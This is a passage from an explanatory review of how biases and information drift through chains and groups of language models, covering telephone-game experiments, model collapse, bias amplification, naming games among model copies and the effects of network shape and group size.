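The convergence theorem assumes that all learners share one prior, and people rarely do. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) simulated chains in which 95% of learners had no preference about a grammatical rule and 5% strongly favoured it. The average learner expected sentences to follow the rule about 52% of the time, but in the long run the chains followed it almost 80% of the time. Learners without a firm view adopt whatever they hear, while those with a strong view hardly change it. When equally strong biases on opposite sides balanced each other, the average stayed roughly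 the same.

They then asked people who would be prime minister after Australia's 2016 election. Two of the four options, John Howard and Gordon Brown, had retired from politics, and Brown's career had been in Britain. Eighty people gave their own probabilities. Another 320 answered after hearing advice from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics but had been drinking. Americans took the advice 60% of the time, while Australians mostly chose Malcolm Turnbull whatever the friend said.

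Navarro and colleagues later built chains from these recorded answers, using each answer as advice to the next person. This is a fair substitute for running the chains live, since each answer depended only on the advice. Turnbull became the most common answer once Australians made up 10 to 20% of a chain. The Americans benefited because they were deferring to people who knew more.

In chains made up only of Americans, Brown received 42% of the answers, although Americans asked directly gave him only 23%, less than they gave Howard or Turnbull. Only about 50 Americans responded to each piece of advice, so the figure is rough, but it is a human case where the group's favourite differed from the individuals' favourite.

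Even identical learners can exaggerate a bias if they misjudge their sources. In another of the simulations, jurors who had heard the same trial each leaned 60% towards the plaintiff and could see the previous juror's vote. They counted the same evidence twice by treating that vote as new evidence from someone 90% reliable, and the long-run share of votes for the plaintiff rose to 67%. Without this mistake, the bias would normally have stayed at its original size, because the jurors sampled from their posteriors and had one source each.

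### From people to copies of a model

These results are relevant to language models because people and models both learn from a limited number of outputs and fill the gaps with their own expectations. Copies of a model that read the same document and then one another's conclusions could also make the jurors' mistake.

But copies with the same instructions start with identical priors. A group of them has no extreme minority to cause the distortion that Navarro and colleagues studied, and no members with an opposite bias to counteract the shared one. Hardy and colleagues had to pay people to give a whole network the same bias, whereas copies of a model share their biases from the start. A system that combines different models is more like the mixed chains, and a model that rarely changes its answer could have influence far out of proportion to its share of the group.

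Another difference is that each person in these experiments took part once and passed information in one direction, while agents in the letter game stay in the group and influence one another repeatedly. Smith and Wonnacott thought two-way contact might make people's language become regular faster, but they had no evidence on this.

Resampling would need two changes before it could work on copies. If unbiased means behaving like the average member of the group, a bias that all the copies share counts as normal and the weights don't correct it. A designer who knows that the options are equivalent could set the standard at an even split instead. The designer would also have to estimate each agent's bias from its behaviour in the group, as was mostly done for Hardy and colleagues' workers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chose M 50.8% of the time when tested alone, so weights based on that test would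 be 0.98 for M and 1.02 for Q, which would change almost nothing.

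## What happens when language models pass text or training data to one another?

Text that passes repeatedly through copies of a language model usually drifts towards the kind of text the model tends to produce. The first pass often predicts poorly where the text will end up, and sometimes shifts it in the opposite direction. Some chains hardly drift, and copies preserve much more when their instructions are strict or when each copy can consult the original evidence as well as its predecessor's text.

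One copy's output can enter another copy's prompt, as happens when agents hand work to one another. This leaves the second copy's parameters unchanged. Developers can also train a successor on the output, which changes the successor's parameters.

### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran transmission chains in which every participant was a fresh copy of the same model. Each copy received only the previous copy's text and an instruction, which stayed the same throughout the chain. The instruction was either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. The chains started from 20 human-written texts, a mixture of scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, and ran five chains of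 50 steps for each combination of text, instruction and model.

Software scored the texts on four properties. Toxicity was the estimated probability that a text is rude or disrespectful, and positivity ran from −1 to 1. Difficulty approximated the years of schooling a reader would need, and length was the number of characters.

One chain of GPT-3.5 outputs began with an insulting message to a former friend. After the model had rephrased the text 50 times, it was still a complaint about the friend, but more polite. When the model instead continued the text for 50 rounds, it became a tribute to someone who had died.

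An attractor is a state towards which a chain pulls content from many starting points. To find one, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 100 chains for each combination of model, instruction and property:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

If the slope *s* is 0, the starting text has no influence on the final value. The attractor's position is the value that the line maps to itself, *I*/(1 − *s*), and its strength is 1 − |*s*|. For example, if *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4 for positivity, the attractor lies at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.6. A text that starts at −1 should reach −0.1 after 50 steps, 0.26 after 100 and 0.40 after 150.

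Every combination had an attractor by this definition, but the definition is loose because any slope between −1 and 1 qualifies. A slope near zero shows only that the starting text no longer predicts the result, and the chains may still end in different places. For example, positivity in the Llama 3 chains split into two clusters, which a single position describes poorly.

Continuing a text produced the strongest attractors and rephrasing it the weakest. To check that this was because continuing gives a model more freedom, Perez and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom produced stronger attractors for every property except length. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors, and they lay near zero toxicity. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to strengthen the attractors for toxicity and weaken those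 for difficulty, perhaps because people agree more about avoiding rudeness than about how difficult a text should be.

The wording of agents' instructions affects how stable a message appears as they relay it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a paper on the validity of experiments with simulated societies, warns that telling agents to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may artificially stabilise its meaning.

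Perez and colleagues also compared the texts after one step with those further along the chain. In most cases the texts differed significantly, though less often when the task was rephrasing. When the task was to write a text inspired by the previous one, Mistral-7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama-3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's. A developer who tested only one step would have chosen the worse model for a chain. The usual test covers only the first step, where a copy reads human writing, so it misses how copies respond to a model's writing in every later step.

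### Loops and randomness

Some chains end up repeating the same few sentences. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, for 50 rounds. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B always chose the most likely next word, it alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama-3.1-8B, given the same opening sentence, alternated between one sentence about a story that "commences" and one about a narrative that "begins".

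Without randomness, the same input gives the same output, so a chain that returns to an earlier sentence must repeat itself from then on. The loops are therefore less informative than the fact that different models settled on different sentences. When Geng and colleagues let the models choose words with some randomness, the chains produced many more distinct sentences and took longer to repeat one.

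This seems to conflict with a result from the telephone game, where more randomness strengthened the attractors for rephrasing and inspired writing, but the two studies measured different things. Without randomness, a chain can get stuck near its starting sentence. Randomness lets it move away, so the model's general tendencies have more influence on the result. If this explanation is right, testing a chain with randomness switched off would understate the drift in a system that runs with it on.

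### What newer models lose and keep

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to run longer chains, with 100 chains of 100 steps for each starting text. Each copy received a message and was told to share the important parts with the next AI agent.

One experiment used ten short texts that presented the same facts about artificial sweeteners in tones ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of expressed certainty. After repeated rewriting, they scored close to 4.4, and the spread between them had shrunk by 87.5%. The researchers scored only every tenth rewrite, so the experiment does not show how much of this change a single rewrite would have revealed.

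Another experiment tracked 26 details in an invented news story about library repairs. On average, about nine survived, and most of the others were lost in the first 20 steps. The name of the city survived in every chain, while percentages, quotations and hedged statements usually disappeared within a few steps. The text shrank from 195 words to about 50. Part of the loss came from the instruction, which asked for the important parts, so each copy had to decide again what those were.

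Emotional tone did not converge in the same way. Five versions of a post about changing jobs ranged from flat to ecstatic. All of them became less emotional, but they did not come together as they would have with a single attractor. The second most intense version ended up flatter than the middle one.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also looked for a political tilt, which comes closest to a choice between equivalent options. They wrote arguments for and against two proposals, new apartment buildings in areas of single-family houses and a controversial speaker at a university. Each side had one argument that people tend to find strong and one they tend to find weak. When all four arguments were passed along together, about 25% of the content of the strong ones survived, compared with 14% for the weak ones. The side an argument took made almost no difference. Arguments in favour kept 19% of their content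 and arguments against kept 20%, a gap that chance could easily explain. Arguments against the speaker did have a slight advantage, but it was under one percentage point.

The most recent chains used models as new as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In a basic chain, eight agents each played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Liu compared this with chains that gave agents more of the earlier record, and with one agent that played all eight games and remembered everything. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores, out of 5, in the last four games for the ten game worlds where the basic chain lost most.

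| What the agents could use | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note whose writer could read the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record, with no notes | 4.29 |
| One agent's own memory of every game | 4.24 |

Switching agents caused no loss as long as the new agent received the record. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries, which accounted for 70% of it for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra in the worlds where each model lost the most. Changing the note-writer's instructions did little to reduce the loss.

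For these two models, a rule that was right in one note was still right in the next almost nine times out of ten, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only about one time in seven. The agents had often seen evidence for the missing rule but left it out because they had not understood that evidence. Even so, the chains kept improving up to the eighth game because every agent gathered new evidence by playing, a source of correction that the copies in a telephone game lack.

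Liu measured knowledge of rules, so these results cannot show which way a preference would drift. They do suggest that better models will not remove the bottleneck, because the strongest models lost little in the easier worlds but still lost a lot in the ones they could barely learn.

### Using a chain to measure a prior

The long-run results of a chain of samplers match their prior, so researchers can also use a chain to measure a single model's expectations. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used this method on GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, without further training.

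In one task, GPT-4 saw ten coin flips and estimated the coin's chance of landing heads. A computer used that estimate to generate ten new flips, and the next prompt showed only those. The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 rounds, starting from chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. By the end, most estimates were close to 0 or 1. A single question would have revealed little of this tendency, because a sensible estimate depends mostly on the ten flips shown.

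A model that simply reported the share of heads it had just seen would drift towards the extremes by chance alone, losing about 72% of the variation in 12 rounds. In Bayesian terms, such copying amounts to a prior that favours extreme coins, but it need not reflect any belief about coins. Zhu and Griffiths compare GPT-4's chains with those in which people learned two names for an object. In Reali and Griffiths's control experiment, however, people's predictions of coin flips mostly moved back towards an even split.

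Zhu and Griffiths had a better check in a separate task, in which GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. They tested whether the prior from GPT-4's chains could predict its new judgements. For proteins that switch a gene on, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a simpler prior that treated all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the simpler prior had a slightly smaller average error. Their method therefore captured some of how GPT-4 makes these judgements, but in this task it improved little on the much simpler prior.

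### The case for amplification

Ren, Guo and colleagues argue in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (NeurIPS 2024) that a model which keeps learning from its own examples will inevitably amplify the biases in its prior.

Their model adds a step to the usual cycle of iterated learning. Before choosing a hypothesis to pass on, each learner does a task or receives feedback that rules out some hypotheses. It then picks the most probable one that remains. After enough generations, the learners place all their confidence in one hypothesis, a peak of the prior among those the feedback allows.

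The argument assumes that learning from a prompt works roughly like Bayesian updating, and that all the learners share one prior, pass on examples, and maximise. Zhu and Griffiths instead treated GPT-4 as a sampler, which would not amplify a bias in a simple chain. Even for maximisers, "inevitably" is too strong, because those that heard one signal per generation in the earlier two-language example lost their bias.

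Ren and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They gave models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku examples of objects that might switch on a light. The models inferred a rule from these examples and used it to write examples for the next round. Within a few rounds, the models became almost certain of their rules. This alone does not show that a bias was amplified, because separate chains could each become certain of a different rule.

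The researchers planted a bias by naming one object "screen" and adding a sentence to the prompt about turning the screen off after the experiment. The examples did not determine the screen's role. Over successive rounds, the models became more confident that the screen was "off", and their confidence grew faster when the hint was stronger. When the examples provided little competing evidence, the models became nearly certain with five of the six versions of the prompt.

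Ren and colleagues see filtering between generations as the main way to control this process. In another test, two rules explained all eight starting examples equally well and differed only in whether the screen was off. In some chains, a program checked each proposed rule against the examples, and the model then revised the rule.

| Model | Examples explained, no check | Examples explained, with check | Screen "off", no check | Screen "off", with check |
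|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (older version) | 4.8 of 8 | 7.7 | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 (newer version) | 5.6 | 7.4 | 80% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 | 7.5 | 90% | 90% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5.5 | 6.5 | 20% | 30% |

The check made the rules more accurate but never made "off" less common, as expected, since both rules passed. Filtering for correct answers doesn't change a preference among equally correct ones.

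A filter that targets a model's preference can limit its growth. In a third experiment, a model repeatedly invented acronyms, using its previous batch as examples. The share of acronyms that were common words rose from between 20% and 50% in the first batch to more than 90% in the last. When the researchers passed on only the acronyms that weren't common words, the final share stayed between 25% and 50%. However, they had to know about the preference before they could filter for it.

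### Training on a model's own output

The same process can change a model's parameters. Ren and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B in rounds. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each question, a second model acting as judge ranked them by helpfulness, and training made the preferred answers more likely. The answers grew longer with each round. The judge may have caused some of this growth, since language models often rate long answers more highly. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth with little loss of helpfulness, but a stronger demand for brevity made the answers worse.

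Most research on training with model-written text is about model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models learn from other models' output. The best-known results are from Shumailov and colleagues, who reported in *Nature* in 2024 that rare kinds of output disappear first and do not return. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines which features of language disappear and whether iterated learning can explain the order in which they disappear.

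The researchers ran ten generations with Llama-2-7B and, separately, with Mistral-7B. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, which became the training data for the next. Every new model started from the same original parameters, just as learners in the theory share one prior, so changes could pass from one generation to the next only through the data. They repeated each condition five times.

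Some chains began with ordinary text and others with artificial text that followed perfectly regular grammar. The researchers also varied whether they passed on all the passages, a random 70%, or the best 70%. To choose the best, they had a larger model score how well each passage conveyed information and whether it contradicted itself.

The table shows two results from an experiment with Llama-2-7B that started from ordinary text. The first row gives the share of regular forms in a set of English verbs, and the second gives a score for how systematically sentences with similar meanings have similar structures.

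| | Start | 1 generation | 3 generations | 10 generations | 10, best passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular verb forms | 62% | 64% | 69% | 87% | 71% |
| Systematic structure | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

A test after one generation would have found that the verbs had barely changed and the structure had improved. By the tenth generation, the verbs had changed a lot and the structure was much less systematic than at the start.

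The details resemble those in models of human language. Rare irregular verbs changed first. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" was still the usual form after ten. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

The structure scores also converged from different starting points. Chains that began with ordinary text ended at 0.31, and those that began with perfectly regular text fell from 0.52 to 0.33. Repeated runs also ended close together. The final level of regularity differed between languages, with Turkish reaching 91% and German 70%. The chains were still changing when the experiment stopped, and Guo and colleagues estimate that 95% of the change would be complete by about the seventeenth generation.

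They consider the early rise in structure most important, which ordinary accounts of collapse don't predict. They argue that the rise was more than the removal of noise from messy text, because it also occurred in the chains that began with regular text. But in those chains the rise was only from 0.52 to 0.54, in five runs. The later fall is much better established.

Passing on a random 70% of passages made almost no difference. Passing on the best 70% preserved the structure and slowed the decline of irregular verbs, but did not stop it. This fits the experiment with the screen. "Wringed" is as clear as "wrung", so a filter for clear communication is unlikely to reject it.

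### Keeping human data in the mix

Training on model-written text does not always cause collapse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), a theoretical study, distinguishes chains of models whose error eventually vanishes or stays near its initial level from those whose error grows. Much depends on whether the human data are kept. Guo and colleagues cite work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) in which collapse did not occur when each generation's output was added to the original data. They also cite Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), who found that even a small share of model-written data can do serious damage. Researchers have used at least eight definitions of model collapse, which may explain part of the disagreement.

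A simple calculation shows how human data could limit a bias without removing it. Suppose people use two equivalent forms equally often, but each model uses the first more often than its training data does, closing a tenth of the gap to 100%. A model trained only on human text would use the first form 55% of the time. If every later model learned only from its predecessor's output, the share would approach 100%. If a tenth of each later model's training data were human text and the rest came from its predecessor, the share would level off at about 76%, or at about 59% if half were human text.

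## How can a group of models be biased when no member appears to be?

A group can be biased even though its members seem neutral, because the usual test measures each model before it has interacted with the others. With an empty memory, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chose about evenly between the letters Q and M. After two rounds, it responded more readily to M than to Q. Models tend to repeat whichever letter has just earned them a match, so the difference grew until the whole group used M.

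### The game with ten letters

The letter game is a form of the naming game, a 1990s model of how a population could develop a shared vocabulary without anyone in charge. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the letter game with ten letters as well as two, and kept the other rules the same. Each group again consisted of 24 copies of one model: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

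At first, partners rarely chose the same letter, and several letters were about equally common. Then one letter took over. Groups of every model except Llama-2-70b-Chat, the least advanced of the four, had a shared letter by round 15. A round covers the whole group, and if it means as many pairings as there are agents, as in the team's later work, each agent had played about 30 times by then.

Ten equivalent letters should each win about a tenth of the runs, but some won far more often than others, and which ones did so differed between models. Individual bias could explain part of this for the two Llama 3 models, because single copies of them already preferred certain letters. Single copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-2-70b-Chat had no measurable preference among the ten, yet some letters still won more often in groups of these models. The evidence for those two models is weaker, because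 27 and 20 runs are too few to show much about any one of ten letters.

A single-agent test works well when the individual bias is strong. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct could choose from the whole alphabet, single copies overwhelmingly picked A, and so did the groups.

The effect also depends on which two names the models choose between. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that groups of Llama-3-70B-Instruct settled on X rather than Y in all 40 runs, and on Alice rather than Bob in all 40, but on F rather than J in only 24 of 40. If F and J were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

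### What changes by the third round

To find out where the preference for M came from, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the histories that agents are likely to have early in the game and recorded its next choice. After one round, an agent can have one of four histories.

| Agent chose | Partner chose | Agent picks M next |
|---|---|---|
| M | M | 99.0% |
| Q | Q | 0.3% |
| Q | M | 95.1% |
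| M | Q | 0.5% |

The agent almost always repeats its letter after a match and switches to its partner's letter after a mismatch. The four histories are about equally likely, and on average the agent picks M 48.7% of the time, which is not reliably different from 50%.

A group that followed this rule exactly would never agree unless it started in agreement. When an agent about to say M meets one about to say Q, they swap letters, so the number of agents about to say each letter stays the same. Agreement, and any preference for one letter, must therefore come from agents departing from the rule.

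The largest departure comes after two mismatches in a row. Suppose an agent chose M and saw Q, then switched to Q and saw M. Under the rule, it should switch back to M, and it does so 84.8% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history chose Q and saw M, then switched to M and saw Q. It should switch back to Q, but it does so only 45.1% of the time and otherwise stays with M.

The next table pairs the eight likeliest two-round histories with their mirror images. Each round shows the agent's letter followed by its partner's.

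| History | Picks M next | Mirror image | Picks Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ, then QM | 84.8% | QM, then MQ | 45.1% |
| QQ, then QM | 93.6% | MM, then MQ | 84.1% |
| MM, then MM | 99.9% | QQ, then QQ | 98.9% |
| QM, then MM | 100.0% | MQ, then QQ | 99.6% |

The percentage for M is the higher of the two in every row. They would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Averaged over the eight histories, the agent picks M 56.3% of the time, and the row with two mismatches accounts for nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50%.

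The prompt may help explain why that row matters so much. It describes a single opponent, "Player 2", so an agent that has mismatched twice seems to be in the position of someone who keeps stepping the same way as a stranger in a corridor. One of the two has to stop adjusting, and the model is much more likely to stop on M. This explanation is a guess, but the asymmetry is in the data.

Matching then amplifies the preference for M. If two agents each pick M with probability 0.563, they match on M about 32% of the time and on Q about 19%. Agents nearly always repeat a letter that has just matched, so their next partners see more M than Q and are more likely to adopt M.

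The single-agent test therefore gave the correct result for the empty history, the only one it covered. Testing with one remembered round would have been no better. Choices after one round favour Q very slightly on average, and Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that a forecast based on them would have been wrong about the winner.

Training a model to follow instructions does not seem to cause the asymmetry. The researchers also tested the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which has not had that training, on two random strings of letters and digits. They searched for a pair on which the model's first choice was almost even, at 50.6% to 49.4%. After a match on the slightly favoured string, the model repeated it 68.9% of the time. After a match on the other string, it repeated that one only 46.6% of the time. This experiment measured one agent's responses, not group outcomes, but the same kind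 of asymmetry appeared, and it appeared a round earlier.

### Measuring every response

The 1,365 possible histories are too many to test by collecting thousands of answers to each. Flint and colleagues used a shortcut. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. The prompt fixed the format of the answer, so the chosen word always came at the same place, and the researchers could read the scores there directly. If the two permitted words have scores *w*₁ and *w*₂, then

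P(first word) = e^(*w*₁/*T*) / [e^(*w*₁/*T*) + e^(*w*₂/*T*)],

where *T* is the temperature. They set *T* to 0.5, which squares the odds, so a preference that would be 60 to 40 at a temperature of 1 becomes about 69 to 31.

Repeating this for every history gives what the researchers call the agent's policy, the probability of each choice given what the agent has seen. They extracted a policy for each of eleven word pairs in each of four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B.

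To check the extracted probabilities, Flint and colleagues had Phi-4 write 1,000 answers to each of 64 histories, using a memory of three rounds. The answers differed significantly from those probabilities for four of the 64 histories, and chance alone would produce about three such differences.

The study defines an agent as "neutral" if its first choice is within roughly 0.7 percentage points of an even split.

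The simulated groups of 24 followed these policies, and interaction within them strengthened, created or reversed a bias. Single copies of QwQ-32B were close to neutral on every pair, but the biases of its groups varied widely in strength.

The four models had nearly identical first preferences between "her" and "his", but when each model was run in groups of its own copies, two models favored one word and two favored the other. The rules, words and group size were the same, so the difference must come from each model's response function, meaning how it responds once it has a history.

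### Why a fixed preference can only grow

The classic naming game has no such reversals. In that model, each agent keeps a list of names. A speaker says one name from its list. If that name is also on the hearer's list, both agents delete all their other names. Otherwise, the hearer adds it. To compare this model with their own results, Flint and colleagues gave its agents a fixed bias, so that an agent with both names on its list says the first with probability *p*, whatever has happened before.

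Let *a* be the share of agents that know only the first name, *b* the share that know only the second, and *c* the share that know both. Averaging over all possible pairings in a large group gives

rate of change of (*a* − *b*) = 2*c* [*p*(*a* + *c*) − (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*)].

When the two names are equally widespread, *a* equals *b*, and the sign of the right-hand side depends only on whether *p* is above or below one half. If *p* is exactly one half, the group favours neither name and the winner is random. If *p* is above one half, the first name pulls ahead, and its lead makes it grow faster. The agents' first words also favour that name, which adds to its lead. A fixed preference can therefore grow, but neutral agents cannot produce a consistent favourite, and agents that prefer one name cannot make the other win consistently.

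A language model's preference can instead change with its memory. It can lean towards "straight" when its memory is empty and towards "gay" after a mixed history. The first choices then give "straight" a small lead, which later responses reverse. Flint and colleagues know of no earlier model of this type in which interaction created or reversed a bias. Phi-4 came closest to behaving as if its preferences were fixed, but its groups still departed strongly from the prediction on five of the eleven pairs.

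It is still unclear why a model responds more readily to one word than to another. Flint and colleagues suggest that patterns in the training text, later training and the wording of the prompt may play a part, but they cannot separate the three. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), which examines where language models' norms come from, likewise notes that the original naming-game experiment was not designed to answer that question.

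### How much is built into the game?

The players earn points for matching, so their eventual agreement is not very surprising. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made two objections along these lines in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. First, they say the program that ran the original experiment narrows an agent's options to the last matched name after a success, which makes further matches more likely. Second, the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games, and the models may be reproducing the known result. Barrie and Törnberg described the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a success and how it would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice is the best move. They were less accurate in predicting the final agreement.

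In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the original experiment, report asking several models whether they were facing one player or a whole population. Every response was "one player". Players who believed this and kept using the first letter that worked would hinder agreement across the population, because different pairs would settle on different letters.

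The objections somewhat weaken the claim that agreement arises spontaneously, but they do much less to weaken the finding of a collective bias. Knowing that players should match gives a model no reason to prefer M, and a rule that keeps the last matched letter treats both letters alike. In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, an agent's memory only adds the newest round and drops the oldest, so narrowed options cannot explain the biases there. The training data may well explain why a model responds unequally to two words, but a test on an empty memory would still miss the resulting bias.

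Another possible explanation is that the models misunderstood the rules, so the researchers asked them about payoffs, past choices and scores. The models nearly always answered more than 80% of each type of question correctly. They were weakest at counting how often a player had chosen a given word. Miscounting could affect how they respond to a mixed history, but would not by itself favour one word.

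The results largely hold when the prompt wording or the details of the game change. Flint Ashery and colleagues still found biased agreement when they rewrote the rules as a story or a bulleted list, and when they replaced the letters with random strings. In the later study, the main effects persisted across changes to the payoffs, memory length and temperature.

A more serious limitation is that the options are single words, with no reason to prefer one over the other. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices, and these reasons became part of the remembered history. Groups of neutral agents still became biased, and the bias still grew with group size. This version costs much more to run, and the researchers have not yet established whether it also produces reversals.

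In the main version, each model had to name its word before giving a reason, so that its own wording could not sway its choice. Even QwQ-32B, which was built to reason at length before answering, had to follow this order. A model that works through its history first might respond to it differently, but these experiments don't show whether it would be more even-handed.

Most of the models in these games date from 2024 or early 2025. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5 mini, but it measures how an agent's choice depends on the overall balance of opinion in its group, so it does not update the naming-game results.

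### Memory and network shape

In all the groups described so far, any agent could interact with any other. Agents in working systems often interact with only a few others, and designers also choose how much each agent remembers.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, varied both. They placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight fixed networks in which every agent had three neighbours. Four of the networks were decentralised, with short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four, which the researchers call centralised, had tighter clusters or longer paths. The agents had a memory of two, five or ten rounds and chose among ten letters. Single copies showed no significant preference in their first choices in 2,000 trials. The table gives averages over 432 runs of 1,600 pairings each, leaving out the five-round memory.

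| Network | Memory | Partners matching at the end | Pairings until the number of letters settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 rounds | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 rounds | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 rounds | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 rounds | 89.1% | 190 |

A longer memory left more competing letters in use on both kinds of network, probably because agents kept responding to choices that their partners had since abandoned. On the centralised networks, it also made groups settle sooner, but into a lasting division in which different clusters used different letters. Agents that linked one part of a network to another matched their partners less often than other agents did. A high rate of matching between neighbours can therefore hide disagreement across the group.

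Mehdizadeh and Hilbert mainly studied how many letters survived, not which ones, so their results do not measure collective bias. They found that a simple rule, picking the letter that partners have used most often in recent rounds, fitted the agents' choices well, and better than a rule based on each agent's own past winnings. Since the rule treats every letter alike, it cannot favour any particular letter, and any collective bias must come from the choices it does not explain.

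They also showed 240 of the histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%. This supports the general pattern but does not show that groups of the three models would favour the same letters. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, most of the early lean towards M came from a single pair of histories, and a difference between models confined to a few histories could easily fall within the roughly 5% of cases where their choices differed.

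A network can change which word wins. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) applied the response functions for the eleven word pairs to networks of 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents. For 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, every run ended in agreement. In 40 of those, the same word won most runs on every network, but in the other two, the winner depended on the network.

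Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In groups of 10,000 where any agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in every run. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, "he" won 95% of the runs. Similarly, "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs in the fully mixed groups, and "short" won at least 94.5% with four fixed neighbours. The simulated agents had identical response functions in both settings, so predicting the winner required knowing which agents would meet, even with all 1,365 of a model's responses in hand.

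Models with fixed neighbours can reach local agreements that constant mixing would break up. These local agreements usually slow agreement across the whole group. With four neighbours each, groups of QwQ-32B took up to twelve times as long to agree as fully mixed groups. But local agreements can also make group-wide agreement possible. Large, fully mixed groups of Llama 3.1 never settled on either "old" or "young", but every group did when each model had four fixed neighbours.

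Passaro and colleagues tested whether the small number of neighbours was enough to cause this by reshuffling all the links before every interaction, so that each agent's neighbours changed but their number did not. The groups stopped agreeing. The researchers also show mathematically that, with reshuffled links, a network in which everyone has the same number of neighbours behaves like a fully mixed group. Whether "he" and "short" win on the four-neighbour networks must therefore also depend on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly.

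## Why does the number of copies change the outcome?

Chance largely decides which option wins in a small group, but its effects average out as the group grows, until even a tiny preference can produce the same winner every time. Eight copies of a model can therefore seem equally likely to settle on any option, although 800 copies would always settle on the same one. This holds when each copy sees only a few others. If every copy reads the whole group's opinions, a larger group may not agree at all.

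### Drift and selection

Population geneticists call the two forces drift and selection. In drift, a gene variant can take over a small population without being useful, because its carriers happened to leave more offspring. Selection is the spread of a variant that has an advantage.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, applies the distinction to text that models write and later models learn from. Suppose a model replaces its training text with *M* words drawn at random according to their current frequencies. A word with share *p* keeps that share on average, but the new batch misses it with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*, and the next model then can't learn it. A word that makes up a thousandth of the text is missing from 37% of batches of 1,000 words, but from only about one in 22,000 batches of 10,000 words. Selection occurs when editors, ranking programs or automatic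 checks favour some texts over others.

### Where the chance comes from

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, built a simple model of drift and selection among agents that read one another's output. Each agent holds a graded belief, such as 60% for label A and 40% for label B, but it can only send a definite word. The listener moves part of the way towards the word it receives:

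new belief in A = (1 − α) × old belief in A + α × message.

The message counts as 1 for A and 0 for B. The adaptation rate α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly one message affects the listener. If α is 0.5 and both agents start at 50%, a speaker who happens to say "A" moves the listener to 75%. The listener now prefers A even though the speaker had no preference, and will probably pass that preference on.

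Randomness arises because the speaker has to turn a graded belief into a single word. If it could send its whole belief, the listener would stay at 50%, and a neutral group would never agree on anything. Sending *m* samples per message conveys the belief more accurately, reducing the variance of the noise to 1/*m* of its original size.

When neither label has an advantage, each is equally likely to win. Tanaka points out that agreement among models is therefore not, on its own, evidence that they reasoned their way to an answer.

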